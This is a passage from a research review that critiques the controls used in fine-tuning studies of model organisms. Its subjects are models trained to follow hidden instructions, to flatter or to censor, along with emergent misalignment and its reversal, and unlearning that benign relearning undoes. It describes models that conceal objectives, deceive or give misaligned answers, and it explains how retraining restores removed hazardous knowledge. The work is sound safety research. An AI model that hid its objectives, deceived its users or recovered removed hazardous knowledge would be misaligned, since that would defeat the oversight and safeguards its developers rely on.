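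Alternatively, the model might have kept its disposition to obey hidden instructions and lost only the ability to read Base64. The team therefore tried an organism whose behaviour didn't depend on decoding Base64. It had learned never to say the word "smile". After 4,000 Alpaca examples, it said the word on 175 of 200 prompts designed to elicit it. Little of the constraint was left, but we can't say how much the Alpaca training changed without a rate from before it.

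Readers of the study suggested that behaviour might be more deeply ingrained in organisms trained on documents than in those trained on example conversations. In reply, the lead author tested an organism that had learned flattery from documents. It flattered the user on 22 of 25 questions before self-report training and on none afterwards. After training, it falsely confessed on four of the 25. Alpaca training gave very similar results. Zero out of 25 is compatible with a true rate of around 10%, but not with one close to the original 88%.

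The edited belief about Ed Sheeran's Olympic medal survived Alpaca training better, falling from 77% to 29%. A "negated" version of the same organism fell similarly, from 75% to 31%. With 48 questions, the margin of error on each figure is about 13 points. This organism would be more useful for testing honesty training, because honesty training could lower the belief by as much as 29 points more than the control did.

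A commenter suggested that Alpaca's off-model answers might have caused part of this belief's decline, and that answers from the organism's own base model might do less harm. This is plausible, given off-model training's effect on mathematical reasoning. It is a less likely explanation for the hidden-instruction organism, which had already trained on 430,000 Alpaca chats while learning its habit and so should have had little left to adapt to. For that organism, it may matter more that the earlier chats were mixed with examples of the behaviour and the later ones were not.

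### Models that their developers trained to censor

When the hidden thing is knowledge, washout can help an auditor. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies two Qwen3 models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they have learned at least some of the facts. If further training erodes the censorship, they answer correctly more often. False confessions are also less of a problem, because a judge model checks the answers against known facts.

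Training on general honesty data, with nothing about the censored topics, raised the share of facts the smaller model revealed over ten attempts per question from 26% to 73%. But training on Alpaca also made both models more truthful. The honesty data did better, though the comparison used only ten development questions. It also compared the best of several honesty datasets with only one version of Alpaca, which favours honesty training. A commenter with experience of these models described the two as similarly effective.

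In a second control, Casademunt and colleagues kept the Alpaca questions but replaced the answers with ones from DeepSeek, a Chinese model that is itself censored. Training on these left honesty about the same or slightly lower, so fine-tuning on any chat data isn't enough to remove the censorship. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the original Alpaca answers, which a Western model wrote, may teach non-Chinese values. If so, Alpaca is not unrelated text, and subtracting its effect would understate the effect of honesty training.

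Africa and Pfau (2026), in *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, avoided this problem by having the model write its own training text. Qwen2.5-32B read blog posts and reasoned about whether a man or a woman had written them. Africa and Pfau trained some copies on reasoning that reached the right answer and others on reasoning that reached the wrong one, then asked them Casademunt and colleagues' 90 questions. Adoption of the Chinese government's framing fell by about 14 points in all four versions, whether the training answers were right or wrong, and the same happened with Gemma 3 27B. They call this "mainly an effect of further training". If they had trained only on right answers, they could easily have credited the improvement to honesty.

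### Are published organisms damaged?

Confessions are also hard to interpret if the organism no longer works normally. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* argues that this is common. Arcadia tested three published collections and found that almost every organism had less consistent preferences than the model it came from. Many were also worse at following instructions, although most still did well on MMLU. One organism based on Qwen3-14B used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. In another test, 15.2% of 18,584 outputs mentioned a fictional AI model or laboratory from the training documents. Arcadia examined 300 of these and judged 41% unrelated to the prompt.

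Commenters disputed parts of this. A developer of AuditBench, the collection that included the Qwen organism, said the team had deliberately trained the Qwen versions without reasoning and had based its main results on Llama. Another commenter objected that the MMLU losses were small and that training an organism to be poetic or humorous should make it worse at following precise instructions. This commenter thought "fried" was too strong and the real problem was that the organisms' quirks were too conspicuous. That would matter for testing whether an auditor can find a hidden behaviour, but not for studying extreme characters or emergent misalignment.

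The objections seem right about the reasoning format and some of the benchmarks. They don't resolve the problem of the leaked training documents, which could give an auditor the answer without any honesty training. Arcadia didn't train the organisms further, so its results don't provide direct evidence about washout.

### How construction changes what an audit finds

An audit can give different results for two model organisms that show the same behaviour equally often. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless quirks in small models, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They matched each quirk's frequency across methods and tried to identify it from the models' internal activations. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.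 It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original organisms but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating an organism's answers. No training method was consistently easiest to audit, though adding the quirk during the model's original preference training often made it harder to find.

Unrelated text mixed into the training data had no consistent effect either. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, Szablewski and colleagues found that the added text made the quirk harder to identify in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) had found that such mixing mostly removed the traces that narrow training leaves in a model.

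Wang and colleagues at Northeastern University re-examined 19 of these organisms and found that a tool for reading words off the activations worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Among their own medical organisms, those with a racial bias revealed more of it if they had kept more medical accuracy, but those with a gender bias revealed less if they had kept more chat quality. Researchers therefore can't simply measure the damage and correct for it.

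Cooney and colleagues gave models a secret about the user's gender, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Their new lie detector, which reads a model's activations when the model is asked whether it lied, worked well on the prompted models but failed on the fine-tuned ones. The results of *Spilling the Beans* may therefore not extend to objectives learned in training, because every hidden objective in that paper came from the prompt.

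These studies tested tools for reading activations, not honesty training, but there is little reason to expect the results of honesty training to depend less on how researchers built the model organism. Some more robust model organisms now exist. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) presents one that conceals software vulnerabilities and largely continues to do so after training that doesn't target this behaviour.

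The table's verdicts on the hidden-instruction and flattery organisms are about how often they still showed the behaviour. The verdict on Casademunt and colleagues is tentative because the advantage over Alpaca comes from only a few questions. Africa and Pfau's control uses the same task with true answers, which isolates the effect of the false answers.

| Study | Intervention | Control text | Result in each arm | Verdict |
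|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Self-report training, with the objective in the prompt | None on its own | F1 score for detecting the objective: 0 before, 0.98 after; control absent | No such control |
| 2026 hidden-instruction study | Self-report training | 500 Alpaca examples | Execution, from 81%: treated 8%, control 8% | Uninformative because of a floor |
| 2026 hidden-instruction study | Generic honesty training | Alpaca examples | Execution, from 82%: treated 12.5%, control 8% | Uninformative because of a floor |
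| 2026 hidden-instruction study, flattery organism | Self-report training | Alpaca examples | Flattery on 25 questions, from 88%: treated 0%, control very similar | Uninformative because of a floor |
| Casademunt and colleagues | General honesty data on censored models | Alpaca examples | Both arms more truthful than before, treated more so | Partly holds |
| Africa and Pfau | Reasoning with false conclusions | Reasoning with true conclusions | Government framing fell about 14 points in both arms | Does not hold |

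## Reversing emergent misalignment

Further training removes emergent misalignment about as easily as it removed the hidden-instruction habit. The cause is harder to identify here, because researchers have nearly always used good answers for this training. The misalignment could disappear because the answers are good, or because almost any further training would remove it.

### OpenAI's re-alignment experiment

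Wang and colleagues at OpenAI misaligned GPT-4o by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it on secure code in batches of four examples. After 35 steps, 0.1% of its replies to the test questions still counted as misaligned, and the team judged the remaining case ambiguous. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same work, reports full reversal after 30 steps, or 120 examples.

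Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% after 35 steps. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, although some were still above GPT-4o's original level after 180 steps. By the end, the model retrained on secure code showed less of the original bad habit, writing insecure code, than the one retrained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from the original domain undoes more of the bad training, while data from another domain mainly stops the misbehaviour from spreading to other subjects.

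The reversal used 2 per cent as many examples as the training that caused the misalignment. This fits Ji and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models return quickly to their earlier behaviour, since GPT-4o had been trained far more to be a good assistant than a bad one.

### What the health advice controls for

The health advice controls for subject matter. It worked nearly as well as secure code, so the reversal can't depend much on the model seeing the correct version of what it had learned to do badly. But both datasets consist of correct answers that GPT-4o had written in the manner of a helpful assistant. A model that had drifted away from GPT-4o was therefore learning to imitate GPT-4o again, which would pull it back towards its original behaviour whatever the topic.

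A more neutral arm would use text that isn't assistant behaviour, such as encyclopedia articles. Neither this experiment nor the later ones described below included one. Its result would be hard to predict, because another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that ordinary text can raise a misalignment score as well as lower it.

The team fine-tuned the normal GPT-4o, which was not misaligned, on human-written code, maths solutions and general answers. Within 5 to 10 steps, some of the resulting models gave garbled replies, and the grader counted some of these replies as misaligned. Faulty human data was only slightly worse than sound human data, and not consistently. Among mostly coherent versions of the models, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset.

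A version of GPT-4o without refusal training reacted more strongly. It scored 7% before any fine-tuning, largely because it sometimes recommended suicide to users with everyday problems. After training on harmless human data, or on examples of cheating at coding tests, the score rose to as much as three times its original level while the model stayed coherent.

When GPT-4o lightly rewrote the human answers, both incoherence and misalignment declined, so the unfamiliar authorship probably mattered more than the content. Training on another model's answers can similarly damage mathematical reasoning. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on human-written text might wash out the misalignment, or it might produce garbled replies that keep the misalignment score high.

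### When the good answers are longer

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again, and also in the opposite order. Each of the 6,000 training questions had a risky and a safe answer. At regular intervals, they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and counted the replies that were coherent but badly misaligned.

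Fine-tuning on bad advice misaligned the model, and about 40 examples of good advice brought its rate of misaligned responses back down. When the model was fine-tuned on bad advice again, it stayed aligned, so the brief training on good advice had apparently protected it.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. They repeated the experiment with safe answers that had about as many tokens as their risky counterparts. This time, a second round of bad advice misaligned the model again, so the immunity had depended on the length of the answers.

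The paper's abstract goes further and describes "apparent rapid realignment largely disappearing" once answer lengths were matched. The text gives no misalignment rates to support this. The caption to the length-matched results still describes realignment, and the discussion describes models that moved repeatedly in both directions. The evidence therefore supports the narrower conclusion that answer length affected how well the realignment lasted. It doesn't establish that good advice stopped working, or how much more slowly it worked.

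Rao and colleagues don't explain why length had this effect. It may be because long answers contain more tokens, so 40 of them provide more training than 40 short ones. A control for a reversal experiment should therefore match the amount of text as well as the number of examples. Matching length doesn't replace an attribution control, though, because the shorter text was still good advice.

### An aligned teacher and unsafe text

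*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) extended OpenAI's comparison of domains to twelve datasets, which crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). For each of three models, the researchers misaligned a copy on each dataset, then tried to reverse the misalignment with good answers from each of the twelve. Most combinations brought misalignment close to zero, whether or not the subject and task matched. A sound summary of a passage about sport has little to do with dangerous medical advice, so this result makes a topic-specific explanation even less likely, although all the treatments were still good assistant answers.

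The same paper also separates the text from the signal that the model learns from it. In ordinary SFT, the words in the dataset are the target. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token. Askin and colleagues minimise

L = Σᵢ KL(π_T(· | x₍<i₎) ‖ π_S(· | x₍<i₎))

where x₍<i₎ is the text before position i, and π_T and π_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the token that comes next. The text only supplies the places at which the two models are compared.

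Suppose a training answer tells a patient to stop taking a prescribed medicine. SFT makes the student more likely to write "stop". Distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities at that point, which might be 2% for "stop" and 70% for "keep", so the same harmful answer can make the student less likely to write "stop".

To realign each student, Askin and colleagues used the original, aligned model as the teacher and 800 of the harmful examples that had misaligned the student. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average misalignment rate dropped from 75.3% to 3.3%. With harmless prompts and the teacher's own answers, it dropped to 0.4%. The paper also reports a drop from 70.1% to 0.4% for Qwen3-14B on unsafe text, but every number in that row also appears in the Llama results for harmless text. This may be a copying error, so the Llama result is safer to rely on.

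Good text is evidently not necessary for reversal, and it is not sufficient to keep a model aligned. Distillation from a misaligned teacher raised misalignment in Llama to 21.8%, from 6.7% in the original model, even though the text consisted of correct reference answers to maths problems.

The reversal on unsafe text was not pure washout, because the training explicitly pulled the student back to the aligned teacher, the model it had diverged from. This made the treatment almost as targeted as possible, even though nothing in the text reveals the target.

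Part of the paper concerns subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from text that does not express them. Ordinary SFT on the aligned teacher's answers, which the researchers had not filtered for safety, also restored alignment to near the original level. This complicates attribution controls, because if researchers ask the original model to write unrelated text for a control, training on that text may itself restore alignment. Training on a different model's answers avoids this problem but may damage the student's abilities.

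### Training on the model's own outputs

The misaligned model could write the control text instead, but that text may preserve the misaligned behaviour. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* describes experiments in which researchers trained misaligned models on selected outputs from those models. This could entrench the misalignment rather than wash it out.

Training a model on its own answers is an important exception to the premise that most further updates erode a recent behaviour, because those answers already reflect the model's habits and so require very little change. *Conditional misalignment* notes that training on unfiltered answers of this kind would produce negligible updates, so to get any effect, one of its experiments discarded every answer that contained a word beginning with "a". When a model is trained on its own answers, the rule for selecting them therefore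 largely determines the direction of the training.

Askin and colleagues used on-policy distillation, in which misaligned students wrote their own answers and an aligned teacher scored each token. The students returned almost to the original level of alignment. As in consistency training, the text came from a misaligned model, but here an outside model supplied the target.

### Misalignment that needs a cue

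The standard test questions can also overstate how well a reversal worked. *Conditional misalignment* tested versions of GPT-4o that had been misaligned with insecure code and then trained on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful chat examples with answers written by GPT-4.1. It asked each model the eight standard questions with and without a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The prompt asked for nothing harmful, but it resembled the insecure-code training data.

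After 10,000 examples, the misalignment rate was 0.41% with the coding prompt, about ten times the rate without it. GPT-4o without fine-tuning scored 0% with the same prompt. The difference is real but rests on few answers. Three trained models each answered the eight questions 100 times, so 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400, compared with roughly one without the prompt. In the model the paper examines most closely, the misaligned answers came from two of the questions.

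Mixing good and bad data from the start hid much more misalignment. When insecure code made up a fifth of the training data and helpful chat the rest, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt. Without that prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4% even when insecure code made up 90% of the data.

Rehearsal may explain why mixing left so much more misalignment than later training did. In a mixture, the model continues to train on insecure code while it learns to behave well in conversation, so it learns to treat the two situations differently. In later training on chat alone, nothing reinforces the misaligned behaviour, so it fades. It fades more completely in ordinary conversation than in a coding format because the new data cover only conversation.

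The researchers repeated the sequence with Alpaca in place of the helpful chats and got consistent results. This comes closer than the other reversal experiments to having an arm trained on generic text. But it can't separate the effect of training on good behaviour from the effect of further training in general, because Alpaca's answers are mostly helpful and harmless too. Both datasets also brought the misalignment rate on standard questions almost to zero, which left little room for either to do better than the other.

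### Matched controls for causing misalignment

Researchers have used much more careful controls in experiments where fine-tuning causes misalignment than in experiments that try to reverse it. Betley and colleagues' original study included a model trained on secure code as a control. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a later benchmark, includes matched controls for twelve of its thirteen harmful datasets across eight open models.

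The benchmark measures eight behaviours, among them deception, sycophancy and discrimination, and leaves out test questions on the subject of the training data. If a behaviour's rate was r before fine-tuning and r′ after it, the shift is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

An increase from 60% to 80% is a shift of 0.5, because it covers half the distance from 60% to 100%. Without this adjustment, a behaviour that was already common could never show a large increase.

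For the four behaviours that graders check against a reference answer, the average shifts were as follows.

| Behaviour | Good answers to the same prompts | Harmful answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | −0.114 | 0.429 | 0.543 |
| Discrimination | −0.007 | 0.236 | 0.243 |
| Hallucination | 0.029 | 0.254 | 0.225 |
| Sycophancy | 0.000 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Average | −0.023 | 0.261 | 0.284 |

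Fine-tuning in general explains almost none of the average increase. Loss of ability doesn't explain it either, since models trained on harmful answers and models trained on good answers differed by only 1.5 percentage points on capability tests. On deception, training on good answers made models more honest than they were before fine-tuning, so comparing models only before and after training on harmful answers would have understated the effect of those answers.

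The one exception among the controls was the Ministral model trained on secure code. Ministral also lost the most ability after training on the harmful datasets, an average of 6.7 percentage points, and had the highest overall misalignment. Fine-tuning seems to disturb this model easily, so its scores probably reflect both damage and misalignment. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so it is unclear whether this result would recur.

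A control can also look aligned only because the test is too narrow. Betley and colleagues trained a second set of control models on data in which the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. These models seemed aligned. *Conditional misalignment* retested this with GPT-4.1 and found misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when questions had a similar educational framing. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both settings. In GPT-4o, the same framing produced misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time.

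### How often insecure code misaligns a model

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*) reproduced the original result in GPT-4o but found it much less reliable in other models. They trained each of 12 open models separately on insecure code and on secure code, and repeated each run with a second random seed. The trained models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about being betrayed by a trusted person, and another model scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. Because even secure code can make a model somewhat less aligned, Schreiber and Goldstein measured the effect as the difference in scores between the insecure-code and secure-code versions.

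Insecure code made only two of the 12 models significantly more misaligned on both seeds: DeepSeek-V3.1, by 3.1 and 4.4 points, and Qwen3-235B, by 1.0 and 1.2. Both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three other models showed the effect on only one seed. One small model, GPT-OSS-20B, was more aligned after insecure code than after secure code.

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice misaligned all 12. Askin and colleagues found misalignment rates above 70% after fine-tuning models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on advice data, so small models can become misaligned too. But medical advice is a less demanding test of whether misalignment spreads, because many of Schreiber and Goldstein's test items concern harm and safety.

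Misalignment from insecure code also appeared late in training. In one DeepSeek run of 40 steps, the model had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8, when its alignment was still close to that of the secure-code model. Across the runs that became misaligned, models had on average learned 93% of the task before any significant misalignment appeared. In GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept almost all of the task performance.

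These results make washout a more plausible explanation for OpenAI's reversal. If misalignment is among the last things a model learns from insecure code, and a gentler run mostly avoids it, then a small disturbance afterwards might be enough to remove it. One reason for caution is that the memorised test answers were also learned recently, yet they survived pirate training. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on 120 passages of neutral text would test the idea directly and cost very little.

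The first five rows of the table cover reversing misalignment, and the last two cover causing it. In the reversal rows, training on correct answers about another subject does not count as a control, because it is a second version of the treatment. Training on Alpaca does count as a control, as it did for honesty training, although here it is far from neutral.

| Study | Intervention | Control text | Result in each arm | Verdict |
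|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues at OpenAI | Correct answers | None | After 35 steps: 0.1% misaligned with secure code, 0.5% with health advice; control absent | No such control |
| Rao and colleagues | Good financial advice | None | Misalignment fell within about 40 examples before length matching; control absent | No such control |
| Askin and colleagues | Good answers from twelve datasets | None | Near zero in most combinations; control absent | No such control |
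| Askin and colleagues | Distillation from an aligned teacher on unsafe text | None | Llama: 75% before, 3% after; control absent | No such control |
| *Conditional misalignment* | 10,000 helpful chat examples | Alpaca examples | Near zero on standard questions in both arms | Uninformative because of a floor |
| *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* | Harmful answers | Good answers to the same prompts | Average shift on four behaviours: treated 0.261, control −0.023 | Holds |
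| Schreiber and Goldstein | Insecure code | Secure code | Treated more misaligned than control on both seeds in 2 of 12 open models, and in GPT-4o | Partly holds |

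## Unlearning and the return of removed knowledge

Generic training could cause some of the forgetting that researchers credit to an unlearning method, just as it can remove a backdoor. It could also undo the unlearning, so that the removed knowledge comes back.

### Could ordinary training have caused the forgetting?

Papers on unlearning in image classifiers commonly include a baseline that continues training the classifier on the retain set alone. If performance on the forget set drops anyway, less of the drop can be attributed to the unlearning method. The baseline therefore serves as an attribution control, though it isn't called one. An equivalent for language models would be easy to build by setting the forget weight in the usual unlearning loss to zero, which leaves ordinary training on the retain set with every other setting unchanged.

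*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares about ten unlearning methods, but not this baseline. Some of the methods differ only in whether they include a retain loss, which hints at what retain-set training does. In one set of runs, Yi-6B had to forget computer code and abstracts of scientific papers over 100 successive requests. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set. At a low learning rate (3 × 10⁻⁶), gradient ascent alone cut this to 16.8%. When the researchers added ordinary training on the retain set, the model still scored 78.8%, so it had forgotten almost nothing. At a slightly higher rate (5 × 10⁻⁶), accuracy with the retain loss fell to 3.6% on the forget set and 3.1% on the retain set, which means the model had broken.

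In the gentler run, retain-set training seems to have preserved the model's knowledge of the forget set. Rehearsal would explain this, because training on some abstracts also reinforces knowledge of similar ones. Generic fine-tuning therefore probably has little effect on knowledge from pretraining. That would fit with the memorised test answers that survived pirate training.

Washout could be larger for facts that researchers install by fine-tuning shortly before they try to remove them. Several benchmarks use such facts, including TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The results in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) also suggest that unlearning looks more durable in tests on fine-tuned facts than in tests on knowledge from pretraining, which is what developers usually want to remove. A retain-only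 control would be most informative on benchmarks like TOFU.

### Testing for knowledge that is still there

Retraining a model on what it forgot is the counterpart of the savings test in human memory, but it may simply teach the model the material again. In 2024, several teams tried to avoid this by retraining on text that didn't contain the answers. Researchers call the return of unlearned material after such training "benign relearning".

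In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that fine-tuning can restore unlearned knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Harry Potter material, trained it to forget that material, and then fine-tuned it on excerpts that left out every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily", but after the last round of fine-tuning it again answered "Hermione Granger". The name came back in more than 70% of tests after light unlearning and was harder to recover after heavier unlearning.

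Deeb and Roger set a stricter standard. They count a fact as removed only if the unlearned weights would have been the same had the fact been different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and after successful unlearning, nothing in the weights should distinguish our world from one in which the year was 1949. To test this, they collected facts that nobody could guess from one another and divided them into five groups of 157. They unlearned all five groups, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. Their measure was

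recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after retraining

Because the original model goes through the same retraining, the ratio accounts for the effects retraining has on any model. In Llama 3 8B, recovery was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested, as long as the unlearning had left the model's other abilities mostly intact.

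The ratio slightly overstates recovery, because guessing among four options gives the right answer a quarter of the time. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores lowers the recovery rate to 83%, which is still most of the knowledge.

The retraining facts in that experiment came from the forget set, but *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on material outside it can also restore removed knowledge. The original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal activations on hazardous text, lowered this to 29.9%, close to guessing. Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set, which covers subjects such as general biology,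 then raised it to 61.6%. With 1,000 examples the model recovered completely, as did models treated with DPO and with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler relative of gradient ascent. Ten examples can't teach a model the answers to a test of 1,273 questions, so most of the knowledge must have remained in the weights after RMU.

### Topic or wording?

Text that doesn't contain the answers can still bring unlearned knowledge back. To find out which text does this best, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called BLUR that ranks relearning text by its relevance to the unlearned topic. For a model that has unlearned Harry Potter, the most relevant text describes Harry himself, and the next tier covers wizards and magic in general. The lowest tier is 20 paragraphs of Lorem ipsum, the scrambled Latin that designers use as filler.

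Hu and colleagues measured recovery with ROUGE-L, which scores word overlap with the original model's answer from 0 to 1. Averaged over three unlearning methods and three benchmarks, the scores were 0.20 for the unlearned models, 0.21 after filler, 0.28 after the middle tier and 0.35 after the most relevant text. They concluded that relearning works better when the text is closer to the forgotten topic. They also wrote that every text improved the score in every case, but in their own figures, filler lowered the score for all three methods on the benchmark about famous people.

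*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong et al., 2026) found two flaws in the comparison. The tiers contained different amounts of text, and each model trained on its text once, so models with larger sets received more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so one measurement at the end could miss its peak. Yoon and colleagues reran the experiment with gradient ascent and NPO, gave every text the same number of updates, and recorded the best score during training. The advantage of on-topic text largely disappeared. On the Harry Potter benchmark, training on lorem ipsum produced about as much recovery as training on passages about Harry Potter.

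The best score is the highest of up to 30 noisy measurements, so it will tend to be too high for both filler and relevant text. The unlearned model has only one measurement, which makes the size of the recovery less certain, but the texts can still be compared with one another.

The Harry Potter comparison had a third problem. The most relevant text gives Harry's date of birth, which is also the answer to a benchmark question, so some of the recovery in BLUR's top tier may have been ordinary learning.

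Yoon and colleagues suspected that the wording of the text matters more than its topic. They measured similarity of wording as

similarity = 1 − d ÷ (length of the longer text)

where d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. They then took a Llama-2-7B model that had learned all of TOFU, trained it to forget ten of the authors, and tested whether it could still give their full names. One test question supplied a date of birth and a birthplace, Kuwait City, and the correct answer was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

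The first relearning set, which was on topic, asked other questions about the same ten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The second set asked for full names, as the test did, but for different authors, such as one born in Taipei. Its similarity to the test questions was 0.45, against 0.23 for the on-topic set. The model recovered the following shares of the forgotten names.

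| Updates | Same authors, different questions | Different authors, same kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

The on-topic set failed even though it contained the names needed to answer the test questions. The scores move in steps of ten points, presumably because there was one question per author, so the drop from 80% to 70% is a single answer. The gap between the columns is much too large to be noise of that kind. Similar wording also did better than a shared topic after the other unlearning methods tested, and in another model, Phi-1.5.

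### What unlearning suppresses

Yoon and colleagues base their explanation on the contents of the forget set. As Qiu and colleagues note, much of the text in a forget set has nothing to do with the knowledge that researchers want to remove. For example, many of TOFU's answers begin with some version of "The full name of the author is" and give the name only in the last few words. Unlearning made the model much less likely to write the opening but affected the name less. Training on other authors' names restored the opening, and the forgotten names came back with it.

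They tested this by writing the opening of the answer for the unlearned model, up to the word "is". The model then gave the forgotten name about 90% of the time. This is better evidence of suppression than any relearning experiment, since the model had no further training that could have taught it the name again. It also fits Zheng and colleagues' account of spurious forgetting.

Two further experiments used knowledge from pretraining. In the first, Llama-2-7B unlearned Harry Potter and was then trained on trivia about other fictional worlds, such as Frodo Baggins's birthday. Its answers about Harry Potter recovered strongly, in some cases exceeding their original quality. Training on passages about Harry Potter had little effect, even though the passages wholly or partly answered five of the ten test questions.

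In the second experiment, the model had unlearned a collection of biomedical articles. The researchers replaced the important terms in sentences from one of these articles with absurd ones, so that two enzymes became "caravans" and their family became "stalactites". Training on this nonsense restored almost all the lost performance in about 24 updates. Nonsense written in the test's question-and-answer format worked much less well, so the model wasn't just learning how to take the test. However, the altered sentences weren't entirely free of the topic, because they kept the abbreviated name of one enzyme and some of the phrases around it.

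Similar wording is a less convincing explanation for the Lorem ipsum result. Yoon and colleagues point out that the filler was about as similar to the Harry Potter test material (0.182) as the passages about Harry were (0.189). But all nine of BLUR's relearning texts scored between 0.177 and 0.225, and any two long strings of letters will match in places by chance. A difference of a few hundredths can hardly explain much, so filler may work for a different reason.

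### Unrelated data in equal amounts

Xu and colleagues started with a Yi-6B model whose accuracy on the forget set had fallen from 78.9% to 0.00% after gradient ascent. They then fine-tuned copies on matched amounts of relearning data from the forget set, the retain set, or unrelated general text. The table gives each copy's accuracy on the forget set afterwards.

| Amount of data, relative to the forget set | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
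|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.28% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.77% | 11.24% | 6.48% |
| 60% | 77.13% | 45.24% | 38.83% |
| 100% | 79.20% | 75.86% | 65.66% |

With little data, recovery depended almost entirely on the content of the text. With the full amount, unrelated text recovered 65.66 points, and the forget set itself recovered only 13.54 more. Unrelated text would therefore have looked harmless in a durability test that stopped at 10% of the data, even though it undid most of the unlearning at 100%. The retain set recovered more than unrelated text at every amount, as expected if related material helps, but the difference was modest compared with the effect of the amount of data.

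These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that the knowledge had been in the model all along, because this model had lost far more than the forget set. Even a model that had never read a particular abstract could predict many of its words, so a score of zero is a sign of collapse. In a run with the same method at a slightly lower learning rate, accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 39.6% to 0%, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense fell from 73.1% to 19.6%. Retraining on the forget set brought the maths score back to 39.9%. Scientific abstracts and computer code contain few grade-school maths problems, so the retraining must have repaired a general ability.

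Methods that change the weights little or not at all did not restore the collapsed model's accuracy. Xu and colleagues tried rephrased prompts, a jailbreak (a prompt designed to bypass a model's safeguards), five worked examples in the prompt, and rounding the weights to lower precision. None raised accuracy above 0.03%, and the model seems to have lost the ability to write. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the model had mostly lost the ability to begin an answer, and giving it the opening of a sentence was enough to bring out a forgotten name.

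### Returned knowledge or repaired fluency

When further training repairs a broken model, its score on the forget set can rise even if it regains none of the forgotten facts. Suppose a fluent model that had never seen the forget set would score 60% on it. Then most of the recovery to 65.66% would come from repair, and only the last 5.66 points would be evidence of retained knowledge. Xu and colleagues do not report the score of such a model, so their figures could reflect a lot of returned knowledge or very little.

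Word-overlap scores have the same problem, because a fluent wrong answer shares more words with the right answer than gibberish does. BLUR's results offer some support for the reading that Lorem ipsum filler mainly repairs fluency. Hu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when the original model assigns a text lower probability. On the Harry Potter questions, the original model's answers had a perplexity of 1.5. The unlearning method SCRUB raised this to 14.0, and filler then raised the overlap score from 0.18 to 0.30. Gradient ascent and NPO kept perplexity below 2, and after those methods filler raised the overlap score by less than 0.01. The benchmark about famous people doesn't fit this pattern, because SCRUB's text again had the highest perplexity but filler lowered its score.

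To separate the two explanations, researchers can give the same later training to a model that never saw the forget set. This control shows how well a fluent model can perform without the knowledge and whether the later training itself teaches the answers, which is a real risk.

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed. They wrote a multiple-choice version of TOFU, fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy on the rest rose significantly. TOFU's questions are about invented authors, and facts about one author reveal nothing about another, so the questions must share patterns that help a model pick the right option. An unlearned model would pick up the same patterns, and its improvement would look like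 the return of removed knowledge.

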